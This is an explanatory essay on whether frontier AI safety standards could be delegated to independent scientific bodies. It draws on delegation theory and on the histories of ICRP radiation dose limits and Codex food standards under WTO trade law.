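# Delegating frontier AI standard-setting to independent scientific bodies

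## What it means to delegate a safety standard to scientists

Governments often leave part of a safety decision to specialists. A parliament requires food to be safe, or workplace radiation doses to be low, and a group of scientists then works out the limit in milligrams or millisieverts. Radiation protection has worked roughly this way since 1928 and food safety since 1963. Since 2023, researchers and officials have proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them.

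Several companies and other organisations ("developers") train frontier AI models and compete with each other. If common safety rules are to cover all of them, someone has to write the rules and revise them as the models change. A developer could write rules that favour its own product. A legislature moves slowly and has few members who could design a test for a model. A ministry could hire people who can, but foreign developers and their governments may not trust one country's ministry to be fair. The remaining option is an expert body, a standing group of specialists who advise on a risk and are chosen for their knowledge, not as delegates of their states. It is uncertain whether such a body could stay independent of the developers and states it would constrain, and whether those states would adopt its recommendations.

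### Four steps from evidence to law

"Letting scientists set the standard" can mean asking them to produce any of four things. An assessment is a report on what the evidence shows, without advice on what the rule should be. A recommendation is an expert body's advice on what the rule or limit should be, with no legal force of its own. A standard is a written requirement or limit precise enough to check compliance against. A binding rule is a requirement that a government has put into law.

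Suppose AI models start helping unskilled people break into the control systems of water plants. The case and all its numbers are invented.

| Step | In the example | Who could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | With the best current model, 12 in 100 untrained volunteers take control of a mock water plant. Without it, 2 in 100 do. | An international scientific panel, or a government research institute |
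| Recommendation | Developers should not release a model that gets more than 5 in 100 volunteers through. | The same panel, or a separate advisory committee |
| Standard | A test protocol: 200 volunteers, 40 hours each, one specified mock plant, a pass mark of 5 in 100 | A technical standards organisation, a regulator's engineers, or the panel |
| Binding rule | No developer may sell access to a model that fails the test, on pain of a fine. | A legislature, or a regulator with powers from one |

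One body could do the first three jobs, or three bodies could split them. The international climate panel and the scientific panel on AI that the UN created in 2025 do only assessment. The radiation commission also makes recommendations, and the international food code consists largely of standards. The fourth job stays with governments, although a law can rely so heavily on an outside standard that they have little choice left.

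How much a law relies on an outside standard depends on its wording. A static reference adopts the standard as it stands on one date, so later versions have no legal effect until lawmakers act again. A dynamic reference also adopts future versions, so whoever revises the standard changes what the law requires. *The Globalization of Health and Safety Standards* (Büthe 2008) describes how trade negotiators faced this choice over food standards in the early 1990s. A fixed list would have required new talks for every update, and they chose automatic recognition.

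Scholars disagree about what counts as delegation. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) includes any grant of authority by two or more states to an international body, even authority only to research and advise. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) requires a formal legal decision that moves policy-making power away from elected politicians and the offices they manage. Something close to this narrower definition is more useful for safety standards. A government delegates when it lets another body settle a question that the government could settle itself. A panel that only makes assessments settles very little, but it may still matter a good deal because non-binding findings can put governments under pressure at home and abroad, as Bradley and Kelley point out.

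### Why a limit contains a value judgement

Risk assessment estimates how harmful something is, and risk management decides how much of that harm to allow. In the water-plant example, the 12 in 100 comes from risk assessment and the 5 in 100 from risk management. No experiment yields the 5. Someone who cares a lot about wide access to good models might pick 10 and someone who drinks the water might pick 0, though both could accept every measurement in the assessment. Even a limit of zero depends on a judgment about how much harm is tolerable, because it gives up the product's benefits.

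Food safety has detailed written rules for this split. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003), the Commission, an intergovernmental body, manages risk, while separate expert groups under the UN's food and health agencies do most of the assessing. The principles call for a "functional separation" of the two jobs, partly to protect the science and partly to reduce conflicts of interest. Where the evidence is uncertain, the assessors have to describe the uncertainty and the managers have to decide what to do about it. The Commission's *Working principles for risk analysis for food safety for application by governments* (2020) call for separation at the national level only "to the degree practicable". The National Academies' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) had already considered where to house the assessors, reviewing the experience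 of US agencies that had arranged the work in different ways.

The split is not clean, though. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization accepts in its *General principles of food safety risk management* that value judgements and policy choices can come up inside the assessment too. In the example, someone has to decide how much computing experience a volunteer may have, whether a partial break-in counts, and whether 40 hours is long enough. Each decision moves the 12 up or down. Under the food rules, the managers settle such choices beforehand, in consultation with the assessors. That helps, but presumably only with the choices that someone thought of in advance. The trade negotiators whom Büthe interviewed saw food safety decisions as political as well as technical, and one of them remarked that "science is not monolithic".

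A government that wants scientists to set a limit can therefore either decide for itself how much harm is tolerable and ask them for a test that detects anything worse, or let them decide how much is tolerable too. The second option delegates a political choice as well as a technical one, and most of the objections to delegation below apply more strongly to it.

### Why governments delegate

Political scientists mostly analyse delegation as a relation between a principal, who grants authority, and an agent, who uses it on the principal's behalf. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues add in *Delegation under anarchy* that the grant must be conditional and revocable by the principal. Here the principals are governments and the agent is the expert body.

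*The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) argued that the need for expertise can't fully explain why governments delegate. An international body does have advantages as a source of expertise, since it can pool knowledge that no single state has and revise its advice without a new round of negotiations each time. But governments can also get expert help without giving up the decision. Elected politicians write very detailed tax law, and ministries routinely hire consultants or keep experts on staff. A government worried about AI could likewise hire machine-learning researchers and still set the standard itself.

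Majone's own explanation for delegation is that it makes policy commitments credible. A majority in parliament cannot bind the next one, so everyone affected by a policy has to wonder whether it will survive the next election. His example is public utilities. A company cannot move a power station once it is built, so politicians may be tempted to force prices below cost, and investors who foresee this stay away. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty US states set up utility commissions, and some economic historians think the purpose was to stop cities from forcing prices down in this way. Similarly, an AI developer that delays a profitable release to meet a safety rule would want some assurance that the rule will still bind its rivals next year, and a body not directly subject to electoral politics might provide it.

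Governments may also want a neutral party between rivals. Suppose several countries agree to fine industrial polluters heavily, with each enforcing the agreement at home. Majone observes that each national regulator will be tempted to go easy on domestic firms, and that the other countries will struggle to tell leniency from honest discretion. Outside supervision makes the promise more believable. This is probably the reason for delegating that fits frontier AI best, because a government that hosts a leading developer has an obvious motive to be lenient towards it. But the same rivalry makes delegation harder to agree on. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when their preferences diverge, or when a body's voting rules don't match the distribution of power among its members.

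Avoiding blame is a less flattering motive for delegating, and it appears on most lists of motives, including Thatcher and Stone Sweet's. If a limit proves unpopular, a minister can blame the scientists.

These motives call for giving experts different amounts of freedom. A government that wants options to choose from should keep the power to overrule its experts, while one that wants to commit itself to a policy should give that power up. Thatcher and Stone Sweet therefore predict that the more a government wants to commit itself, the more power it will delegate and the weaker its later controls will be. However, Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European Union legislation that gave powers to the European Commission, and found that legal constraints on those powers were generally more associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency, a result he called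 surprising. It suggests that governments that delegate in order to commit themselves still want some control.

This whole literature also calls for caution because a list of benefits shows why a body would be useful, but usefulness alone doesn't lead governments to create one. Thatcher and Stone Sweet acknowledge that governments can respond to the same problem in many ways, and that local history and existing institutions strongly influence which one they choose.

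### What delegation costs

The first drawback is that the scientific body may drift from what the governments wanted. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish an agent that puts in too little effort ("shirking") from one that moves policy towards its own preferences ("slippage"). An AI panel might shirk by producing bland reports late. Slippage could occur if its members cared more about rare disasters than the governments do and chose thresholds to match. Governments can limit drift with narrow mandates and close supervision, but supervision costs money, and a tightly controlled body provides less of what they sought by delegating.

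Capture is a form of drift in which a body comes to serve the firms or states it was meant to constrain. Outsiders can lobby the governments that instruct the body, or they can influence the body directly. Developers are well placed to influence it directly, since they employ many of the people who understand the models best. States can also capture a body, but some are better able to than others. Bradley and Kelley note that an institution can be more independent of some countries than of others; the United States has strong controls over the World Bank, while other members have weak ones.

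Delegation also raises a problem of accountability. Majone writes that a government can transfer its powers to an agency but not its own legitimacy, and he thinks this loss is sometimes the greatest drawback of delegating. Such criticism has since grown. Voigt's *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* discusses the charge that unelected expert bodies promote technocracy at democracy's expense, and some political scientists' further claim that these bodies strengthen populists. By 2022 research had turned to the undoing of such arrangements, and *Reversing delegation?* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) examines politicisation and "de-delegation".

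Majone's remedy is to keep the agency independent and make it accountable through duties to publish its reasons, public hearings, and review by courts. That seems right for a national agency, but it is harder to apply to an international body, which has no single parliament or court above it. The founders of such a body would have to write equivalent duties into its rules from the start.

### Five checks of independence

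Nearly every expert body has "independent" in its title or description, so it helps to break the word into questions that can be answered. Bradley and Kelley offer a starting list: how precise the mandate is, how much oversight states keep, how the body makes decisions, where its money comes from, and how easily a state can leave. Their concern is control by states, so a body that constrains companies needs a slightly different list.

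1. Who appoints and removes the members? A government that can dismiss an expert over an unwelcome finding has a hand in the findings.
2. Who pays? Voluntary contributors can stop contributing, and even compulsory dues are not safe: in the 1990s the United States withheld its UN dues to force reforms. When Iran and the United States set up a tribunal for their mutual claims, by contrast, they put the money aside in advance so that neither could squeeze it later.
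3. Who sets the agenda? France's competition authority, as Majone described it in 1998, could not open its own investigations. An AI panel that could only answer questions from governments would have the same handicap.
4. Who edits the text? If every state must agree to the wording, every state has a veto over it.
5. Whose evidence does the body use? Experts who cannot test a model themselves depend on the tests that its developer ran and chose to share.

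Bradley and Kelley's list has no equivalent of the fifth question, which may be the hardest one for AI because a panel could have secure funding, long terms and full control of its text and still learn only what developers choose to share. Their list does include ease of exit, but that has more effect on whether states stay than on what the experts write.

A high score on all five protects the experts but may deter the governments that must adopt their advice for it to take effect. Bradley and Kelley expect a state to give up more when it delegates to a more independent body, because the state then finds it harder to keep policy close to its own preferences.

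A body's formal independence, meaning the protection written into its rules, can also differ from its actual independence, meaning its freedom from influence in what it decides. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but Hawkins and colleagues judge that they had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results. Majone describes a smaller case in Britain, where the law had separated the water pollution regulator from the environment ministry. The regulator's first head resigned, allegedly because a minister in that ministry had pressed the regulator to spare a textile firm near his constituency from a strict discharge permit.

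## Radiation protection since 1928: a private commission whose advice becomes law

Radiation protection is the oldest example of scientists setting safety limits for many governments at once. Most of those limits trace back to one private body, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a charity with a small office in Ottawa. No treaty created it and no government has to follow it, but legislation in most countries "adheres closely" to its recommendations, according to ICRP's *Governance* page. Under Thatcher and Stone Sweet's narrow definition, governments have delegated nothing to ICRP because they never formally transferred a power to it. Each government copies ICRP's numbers into its own laws and can stop doing so.

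### From a radiologists' committee to a system of dose limits

Doctors began using X-rays soon after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, and some developed burns and cancers. Britain, Germany and the United States produced early national guidance. In 1928 the second International Congress of Radiology, held in Stockholm, set up an International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, from which ICRP dates its founding. The committee's first advice dealt mostly with shielding and working conditions, and included a seven-hour day and at least a month's holiday a year. In 1934 it added a dose limit of 0.2 roentgen a day, which in modern units allowed a full-time worker about 500 millisieverts (mSv) a year. The millisievert measures dose weighted for the harm it is likely to do. Most people get 2 or 3 mSv a year from natural sources, and ICRP's present limit for workers averages 20 mSv a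 year.

By 1950 the use of radiation had spread well beyond hospitals, and the committee reorganised itself and took its present name. It started its own publication series in 1959. In the first issue, it told users of radiation to keep doses "as low as practicable", according to the background to a rule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in 2026. It developed the current system in three later sets of fundamental recommendations, from 1977, 1990 and 2007.

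Before 1977, regulators limited external radiation and the intake of each radioactive substance separately, so it was hard to add up one worker's total risk. ICRP's 1977 recommendations supplied a common scale, the effective dose:

E = Σ (w × H)

Here H is the dose to one organ, adjusted for the type of radiation, and w is a weight for that organ's share of the total harm. The lungs have a weight of 0.12, so 100 mSv to the lungs alone counts as 12 mSv to the whole body. ICRP also began to treat two kinds of harm differently. Tissue reactions such as skin burns appear only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below the threshold prevents them. Cancers occur at random, and a higher dose makes a cancer more likely but not more severe.

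Longer study of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki pointed to a higher cancer risk than ICRP had assumed. In its 1990 recommendations, ICRP therefore cut the limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. In 2007 it kept the limits, updated the weighting factors for organs and added a framework for protecting the environment. It is now revising the whole system again, and nearly 700 people from more than 50 countries attended its symposium in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, according to ICRP (2026).

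### Why a dose below the limit still counts

The system has three principles. Justification means that any activity exposing people to radiation must do more good than harm. Limitation means that no worker or member of the public may receive more than a set dose from regulated activities. Optimisation means keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account.

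An invented case shows how optimisation and limitation differ. A hospital has a good medical reason to build a new X-ray room, where a technician would receive 6 mSv a year. A lead screen costing £2,000 would reduce that to 2 mSv, and adding a second screen costing £50,000 would reduce it to 1.9 mSv. All three doses are well under the 20 mSv limit, so limitation alone requires neither screen. Optimisation requires the first screen but probably not the second.

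The case for going below the limit rests on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), under which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to dose all the way down to zero:

extra risk = slope × dose

ICRP estimates that each 1,000 mSv of radiation adds about 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. At that rate, 20 mSv adds about 0.1 percentage points and 1 mSv about 0.005. The estimate is based mainly on atomic bomb survivors, most of whom received their dose in an instant. ICRP halves the risk per unit of dose calculated from the survivors, because it expects small or slow doses to do less damage per unit. The size of that reduction is partly a scientific judgement.

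Nobody can check the model directly at low doses. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers, according to the NRC. If 100,000 Americans each received 10 mSv, the model would predict about 50 deaths on top of the roughly 20,000 expected without the exposure, but chance alone could easily move the 20,000 up or down by more than 100. Differences in smoking and diet would make the extra deaths even harder to detect. According to ICRP's 2007 recommendations, the support for the model from population studies is "considerable, although not decisive", and the survivors' data become hard to interpret below around 100 mSv.

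If the model is right, no dose limit marks the point where harm begins, so whoever sets a limit has to decide how much risk is tolerable. When the NRC revised its rules in 1991, for example, it chose a worker limit that made the risk of death from radiation-induced cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. ICRP makes the same kind of choice. It handles both risk assessment and risk management, which food safety rules are meant to keep in separate bodies, and ICRP itself names "value judgements" as one basis of its system.

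### From UNSCEAR to national law

The evidence passes through several institutions before it becomes law. The UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, when fallout from weapons tests was alarming many governments. Member states send scientists to the committee, which publishes assessments of doses and health effects but does not recommend limits. ICRP uses these assessments and the work of its own committees to recommend principles and numerical values. National bodies then write the regulations.

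The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental agency in Vienna, then turns the advice into requirements in its Basic Safety Standards, which ICRP describes as "based heavily" on its own recommendations. Governments first get a formal vote at this stage, when the agency's Board of Governors approves the text. The standards bind the IAEA's own operations and the projects it assists, but other states can choose whether to use them.

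The European Union goes further. Under the treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), member states jointly adopt a directive on radiation protection, and each must then change its own law by a fixed date. A ministry that dislikes a new limit can argue against the draft but must comply once the directive passes.

National law is the last step. Regulators generally write the number itself into their rules, so, as with a static reference, a change in ICRP's advice doesn't change the law until the rules are amended. This delay gives a government time to consider the change, but it also makes it easy to do nothing.

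### The eye-lens limit of 2011

The dose limit for the lens of the eye shows how the chain works in practice. A high enough dose to the lens causes cataracts, and the people most exposed include cardiologists who guide instruments through blood vessels under X-ray. ICRP long treated cataract as a tissue reaction with a high threshold, and in 2007 it kept the worker limit for the lens at 150 mSv a year. In April 2011, after reviewing newer studies, it lowered the estimated threshold to 0.5 gray (500 mSv for X-rays) and cut the recommended limit accordingly.

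| Who | When | Worker limit for the lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICRP (recommendation) | April 2011 | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, at most 50 in any one year |
| IAEA Basic Safety Standards | Interim edition 2011, final edition 2014 | Same |
| Euratom directive | December 2013, with national laws due by February 2018 | Same |
| United Kingdom | January 2018 | 20 mSv a year, with five-year averaging allowed in some cases |
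| Japan | April 2021 | Same as ICRP |
| Canada | 2021 | 50 mSv a year |
| United States | Not adopted | 150 mSv a year |

The IAEA adopted the cut within months because it happened to be finishing a new edition of its standards. Countries took another seven to ten years to adopt it, even when they agreed with it. Canada, which hosts ICRP's headquarters, adopted only part of it.

The United States has kept its higher limit despite domestic advice to lower it. In 2016 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a scientific body chartered by Congress, recommended a limit of 50 mSv a year. In its 2026 proposal the NRC calls the findings preliminary and keeps the limit at 150. It adds that this annual limit is already less than half of ICRP's new threshold, but the comparison is weak because the threshold is for dose accumulated over the years. A worker exposed at the American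 limit every year would pass 500 mSv in the fourth year, while a worker at ICRP's limit would take 25 years to reach it. Most workers receive far less than either limit, so the number of people affected is probably small.

Elsewhere in the same proposal, the NRC argues against basing its whole system on thresholds, citing growing evidence that cataracts may occur at lower doses or have no threshold at all. It apparently considers this evidence good enough to support that argument but not to justify lowering the limit.

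### How independent ICRP is

Of the five checks of independence, ICRP does best on control of its agenda and text. Its Main Commission, made up of a chair and up to twelve other members, decides what to work on and approves every publication, and no state can block any of the text. At the end of 2025 ICRP had 31 active task groups, on subjects from the disposal of radioactive waste to the protection of astronauts. A task group drafts a report, which is reviewed by one of four standing committees and then by the Main Commission. ICRP also posts every draft for public consultation, and organisations such as the World Health Organization and the IAEA advise and comment.

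Appointments are more closed, because the commission elects its own members, who serve four-year terms. No minister can dismiss them, which is better protection than many national agencies have, but nobody else outside the commission can either. A group that chooses its own successors may well choose people who share its assumptions. The thirteen members are also the charity's trustees.

ICRP's report for 2025 counts 430 participants, including 75 early-career mentees. Members are unpaid volunteers, so they need a salary from elsewhere. The chair, Werner Rühm, also works at Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection, a public body that has to apply the advice he leads the work on. This arrangement is cheap and gives ICRP access to people with practical experience, but employers decide how much time their staff can spend on the commission.

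ICRP's money comes from governments, industry, agencies, foundations and individuals. The annual report shows total income of 1.0 to 1.3 million Canadian dollars in each of four years. Contributions made up 72 to 87 per cent of this income, and royalties made up most of the rest. ICRP spent more than it took in during three of the four years. A body this small can't easily absorb the loss of a large contributor. Any funder could in principle use that as leverage, though nothing in the accounts suggests that one has.

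The last check concerns evidence, much of which ICRP gets from outside the industry that its limits constrain, an advantage that an AI body would lack. The industry does not own the study of atomic bomb survivors, which is ICRP's most important source. Governments and universities pay for much of the other research, and scientists publish the results. Employers hold the dose records of nuclear workers, but a reactor operator can't hide the general effects of radiation on human tissue.

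### Charges of leniency and of excess caution

Critics of nuclear power have long accused ICRP of being too close to the industry. They can point to Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident, which reported that the country's power companies had paid travel costs for Japanese members of ICRP. In September 2025 ICRP held a workshop on the "practicality" of its system in partnership with the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Critics can also cite ICRP's stated objective of protecting people "without unduly limiting the individual or societal benefits" of radiation. The European Committee on Radiation Risk, a private group that grew out of a 1997 meeting called by Greens in the European Parliament, criticizes ICRP's science. It argues that ICRP greatly underestimates the danger of radioactive material inside the body, in some cases by a factor of a hundred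 or more. Radiation authorities have not adopted its figures.

ICRP answers the charge of bias mostly by pointing to its procedures. It invites members as independent experts rather than representatives of their employers, draws on a wide range of funders, and opens its drafts to comment from anyone. These are reasonable protections, but public consultation favours groups with the time and staff to respond, and the industry has plenty of both. ICRP's recommendations are stronger evidence against a simple pro-industry bias. It cut its recommended dose limit for workers by more than half in 1990 and its limit for the lens of the eye by almost 90 per cent in 2011, and both cuts created costs for nuclear operators and hospitals.

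Critics on the other side say LNT frightens people about harmless doses and makes nuclear power needlessly expensive. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the model. The petitioners argued that low doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. Their requests included doubling the worker limit to 100 mSv a year, raising the public limit to the same level, and ending the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, in part because no authoritative national or international scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

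ICRP is less certain of LNT than its critics often suggest. In 1977 it warned that the true risk at low doses might be lower than a deliberately cautious straight line implies, and advised great caution in using such estimates to choose between alternatives. It regards LNT as a prudent basis for planning, but not as proven at 1 mSv. Its current task groups include one on inferring risk at low doses and another on "reasonableness and tolerability", so it evidently accepts that the question of when to stop reducing doses needs more work.

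The dispute lasts because, where the data can't distinguish a small risk from none, people who weigh the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear power differently can each find an assumption to object to. Attacks from both sides don't show that ICRP's middle position is right.

### The United States since 2025

The United States had been selective about ICRP's advice long before 2025. The NRC adopted most of the 1977 recommendations only in 1991. It also adopted the new advice on public exposure then, but rejected the cut in the worker limit from 50 mSv to an average of 20. In 2008 its staff proposed aligning the rules with the 2007 recommendations. The commissioners approved some of that work in 2012 but again rejected a lower worker limit. When the NRC asked for views in 2014, it received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the revision, largely because the writers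 doubted that the safety gain justified the cost. The NRC dropped the project in 2016, saying that its existing rules gave adequate protection.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, pushed toward looser rules. It told the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits instead. The order stated that the two "lack sound scientific basis", the American Institute of Physics reported, and that they made nuclear plants guard against radiation below natural levels. Its wider aim was to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

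The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and those that contractors run for it, acted first, removing the ALARA requirements from its regulations by the spring of 2026. AIP described the reactions in Congress and among nuclear experts as mixed. The NRC's rules apply much more widely, covering commercial power plants and most civilian uses of radioactive material, including in hospitals.

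The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026 and published it formally two weeks later. It declined to adopt the determinate limits that the order had suggested. Such limits would need a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and the NRC found no scientific consensus that one exists. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the American annual limit for workers. It also found no alternative to LNT that scientists broadly accept and regulators could use. The NRC therefore keeps the linear model and the numerical dose limits, though it says it will stop stressing the absence of a threshold.

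The NRC proposes to remove ALARA from its regulations altogether. It would replace the general duty to reduce doses as far as is reasonable with a "graded approach", in which set dose levels trigger progressively stricter measures so that nobody exceeds the limit. Whether the invented hospital had to install the £2,000 screen would no longer depend on anyone's view of what is reasonable. The hospital could leave the screen out if 6 mSv fell below the level that triggers such a measure.

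The NRC complains that "reasonable" has lost its meaning in practice. Operators can't tell when they have done enough, inspectors can enforce the duty unevenly, and some plants spend far more to avoid a given dose than it is worth under the NRC's own guidance. But when the NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, it defended ALARA on the ground that it required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. In the 2026 proposal, the NRC says that this description is still correct. It presents the change as a response to regulatory experience, but it had much of that experience in 2021, and the clear difference since then was the president's instruction.

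The expected savings are also modest. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates them at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry and under $1 million for regulators, though it could not quantify every benefit. If ALARA were a serious obstacle to building reactors, the savings would probably be larger. The main gain may be faster licensing and design of new reactors, which is harder to estimate. NRC chairman Ho Nieh made roughly that case to reporters, saying he expected little change at existing large plants but faster progress for companies designing small ones (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

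Nieh also stressed that the dose limits would stay the same. Their numerical values would, but the proposal adds ways to exceed them. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if they stayed within multi-year limits. Operators could apply for higher limits for members of the public, case by case and with extra controls. After some unplanned overexposures, a five-year dose assessment would replace the reporting requirements. McDermott also reports the NRC's assurance that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. A worker who received the full 50 mSv every year would pass 100 mSv in the third year, which is about where the survivors' data start to show a clear effect. A dose spread over years, though, probably does less harm than one received all at once.

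The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* pointed to a tension between the two halves of the proposal. If any dose carries some risk, as the NRC still accepts, then reducing doses below the limit still prevents some harm. That objection seems correct, but it doesn't settle how much a reduction is worth. A fixed trigger could be a sensible way to decide that, provided the NRC sets it low enough. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a policy group that favours new reactors, welcomed the decision to keep LNT but also had concerns about other parts of the proposal. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that existing operators would be allowed to change their programmes but not required to.

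The NRC had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. The executive order had set a deadline of 23 November, according to an NRC meeting notice. A schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), current at 1 September, gave 17 February 2027 instead. Two weeks later, Nieh told Reuters that the wider overhaul would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026). ALARA remains in the NRC's regulations until the agency finishes.

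ICRP cannot prevent the change, and the United States has suffered no obvious penalty for its earlier refusals. But ICRP's advice still had some influence. When a president told the NRC to rethink the linear model, the NRC kept it, mainly because it could find no alternative that the scientific community supported. The advice was easier to reject where it rested on values. How much to spend on avoiding a small risk is a political question, so the NRC could drop ALARA without disputing ICRP's reading of the evidence.

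Even so, the NRC maintains that its graded approach satisfies both the IAEA's requirement on optimisation and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that calls for doses as low as reasonably achievable. Other parties to the treaty can question that reading at review meetings, but no court will rule on it, so the NRC in effect judges its own compliance.

The NRC lists global competition in energy-intensive technologies, such as artificial intelligence, among its reasons for urgency. Such competition would put more pressure on a standard for AI itself, and the harm from refusing that standard would spread more widely. When the United States declines to adopt a radiation dose limit, the extra risk falls mainly on people in the United States, but a frontier AI model released under lax rules in one country can reach users almost anywhere.

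## Food safety standards since 1963: from voluntary code to reference in trade law

Governments vote on the standards in the international food code, and separate committees of scientists advise them. In radiation protection, by contrast, ICRP's scientists approve their own recommendations without a government vote. The food code has been voluntary since it began in 1963, but since 1995 a country whose limit is stricter than the code's has risked having to defend that limit in a trade dispute.

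### Governments vote and experts advise

The Codex Alimentarius Commission adopts the standards. Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, traces the commission to resolutions that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) passed in 1961 and 1963. Any member of either agency can join, and 188 countries and the European Union have. International industry associations and consumer groups can attend and speak as observers but can't vote. The secretariat in Rome had 13 staff when Pereira wrote in 2008.

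Specialised committees of government delegates do most of the drafting, on subjects such as pesticide residues, veterinary drugs or food labelling. Pereira notes that very little usually remains to discuss by the time a standard reaches the full Commission.

The scientific advice comes from expert groups that FAO and WHO run jointly. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) covers additives, contaminants and veterinary drugs, and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) covers pesticides. Countries have no seats in these groups. Pereira considers their work the critical stage of the procedure, because their reports heavily influence the later stages, where governments have relatively little effect on the outcome.

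Much of the Commission's output consists of maximum residue limits, the largest amounts of a pesticide or veterinary drug allowed in a particular food. By the end of 2024 it had adopted 6,453 for pesticides alone, according to the Codex Alimentarius' *Pesticide Residues in Foods and Feeds Database*.

### From toxicology to a residue limit

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle put on more lean meat. When JECFA set a safe intake for it in 2004, it relied on a study in which six healthy men took rising doses while researchers monitored their hearts. The highest dose without an effect was 67 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight. JECFA divided this by 50 as a safety margin, mainly because some people react more strongly than others, and rounded the result down. That gave the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable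 risk:

67 ÷ 50 ≈ 1 µg per kilogram of body weight per day

A person weighing 60 kg can therefore take in 60 µg a day. JECFA also looked at how much of the drug stays in the meat when farmers use it as directed, and proposed limits of 10 µg per kilogram in muscle and fat, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. To check such limits, it assumes a deliberately heavy daily diet of 300 g of muscle, 100 g of liver and 50 g each of kidney and fat. If all of that meat contained ractopamine at the limit, the total would be:

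(0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 40) + (0.05 × 90) + (0.05 × 10) = 12 µg

That is a fifth of the acceptable intake. The sum covers only ractopamine itself, and JECFA also has to allow for the substances ractopamine breaks down into.

JMPR proposes pesticide limits based on how much residue it estimates is left when farmers apply a product as its label permits, then checks that people's diets would still be safe. A food that exceeds the limit is therefore more often a sign of misuse than a danger to whoever eats it.

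The proposed number then goes through a procedure of eight steps, which Pereira sets out:

1. The Commission decides to develop a standard.
2. The secretariat obtains the expert groups' advice.
3. Governments and observers comment on a first draft, including on what it would mean for their economic interests.
4. The relevant committee amends the draft.
5. The Commission adopts it as a draft standard.
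6. Governments and observers comment again.
7. The committee amends it again.
8. The Commission adopts the final standard.

Uncontroversial texts can skip steps 6 and 7 if two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour. The Commission normally decides by consensus, but if that fails, a simple majority is enough to adopt a standard.

The procedure is slow even when nobody objects. In January 2026 JMPR evaluated 38 pesticides, and its recommendations included a limit of 1.5 milligrams per kilogram for the insecticide cyfluthrin in dried grapes, according to the International Nut and Dried Fruit Council's *FAO/WHO*. The pesticide committee was not due to meet until September 2026, and the Commission's next session is likely to be in July 2027. If the Commission adopts the limit at that session, the process will have taken about eighteen months from JMPR's recommendation.

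### What changed in 1995

For its first three decades, the Commission asked each government whether it accepted a standard, and a government that did not faced no legal pressure to explain why. This changed when the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in January 1995. WTO members are bound by the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), which is meant to stop governments from using health rules as disguised trade barriers. For food safety, the agreement uses Codex standards as the outside benchmark for what counts as a genuine health rule.

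- Under Article 3.1, members must base their food safety measures on international standards where these exist.
- Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to an international standard counts as necessary to protect health, and WTO judges presume that it is lawful.
- Under Article 3.3, a member may keep a stricter measure if it has a scientific justification, or if it has chosen a higher level of protection in line with Article 5. Article 5 requires a risk assessment, so both routes lead back to scientific evidence.
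- Annex A names the Codex Alimentarius Commission as the source of international standards for food safety.

Article 5.7 also allows a government to adopt provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, but the government must look for better evidence and review the measures within a reasonable time.

Codex standards are still not binding. Suppose Codex allows 10 µg of a drug per kilogram of beef and an importing country allows none. The importer has broken no rule by being stricter. But if an exporter brings a case, the importer has to show a risk assessment that supports its ban, whereas a country that had adopted the Codex limit would have almost nothing to prove. If the importer loses and still keeps the ban, the WTO can let the exporter raise tariffs on the importer's goods, but it can't change the importer's law. The standard therefore works as a safe harbour, and departing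 from it takes money and effort.

The agreement also recognizes standards that Codex adopts later, as the negotiators Büthe interviewed had intended. A vote in the Commission can therefore weaken a country's legal position without the country signing anything new.

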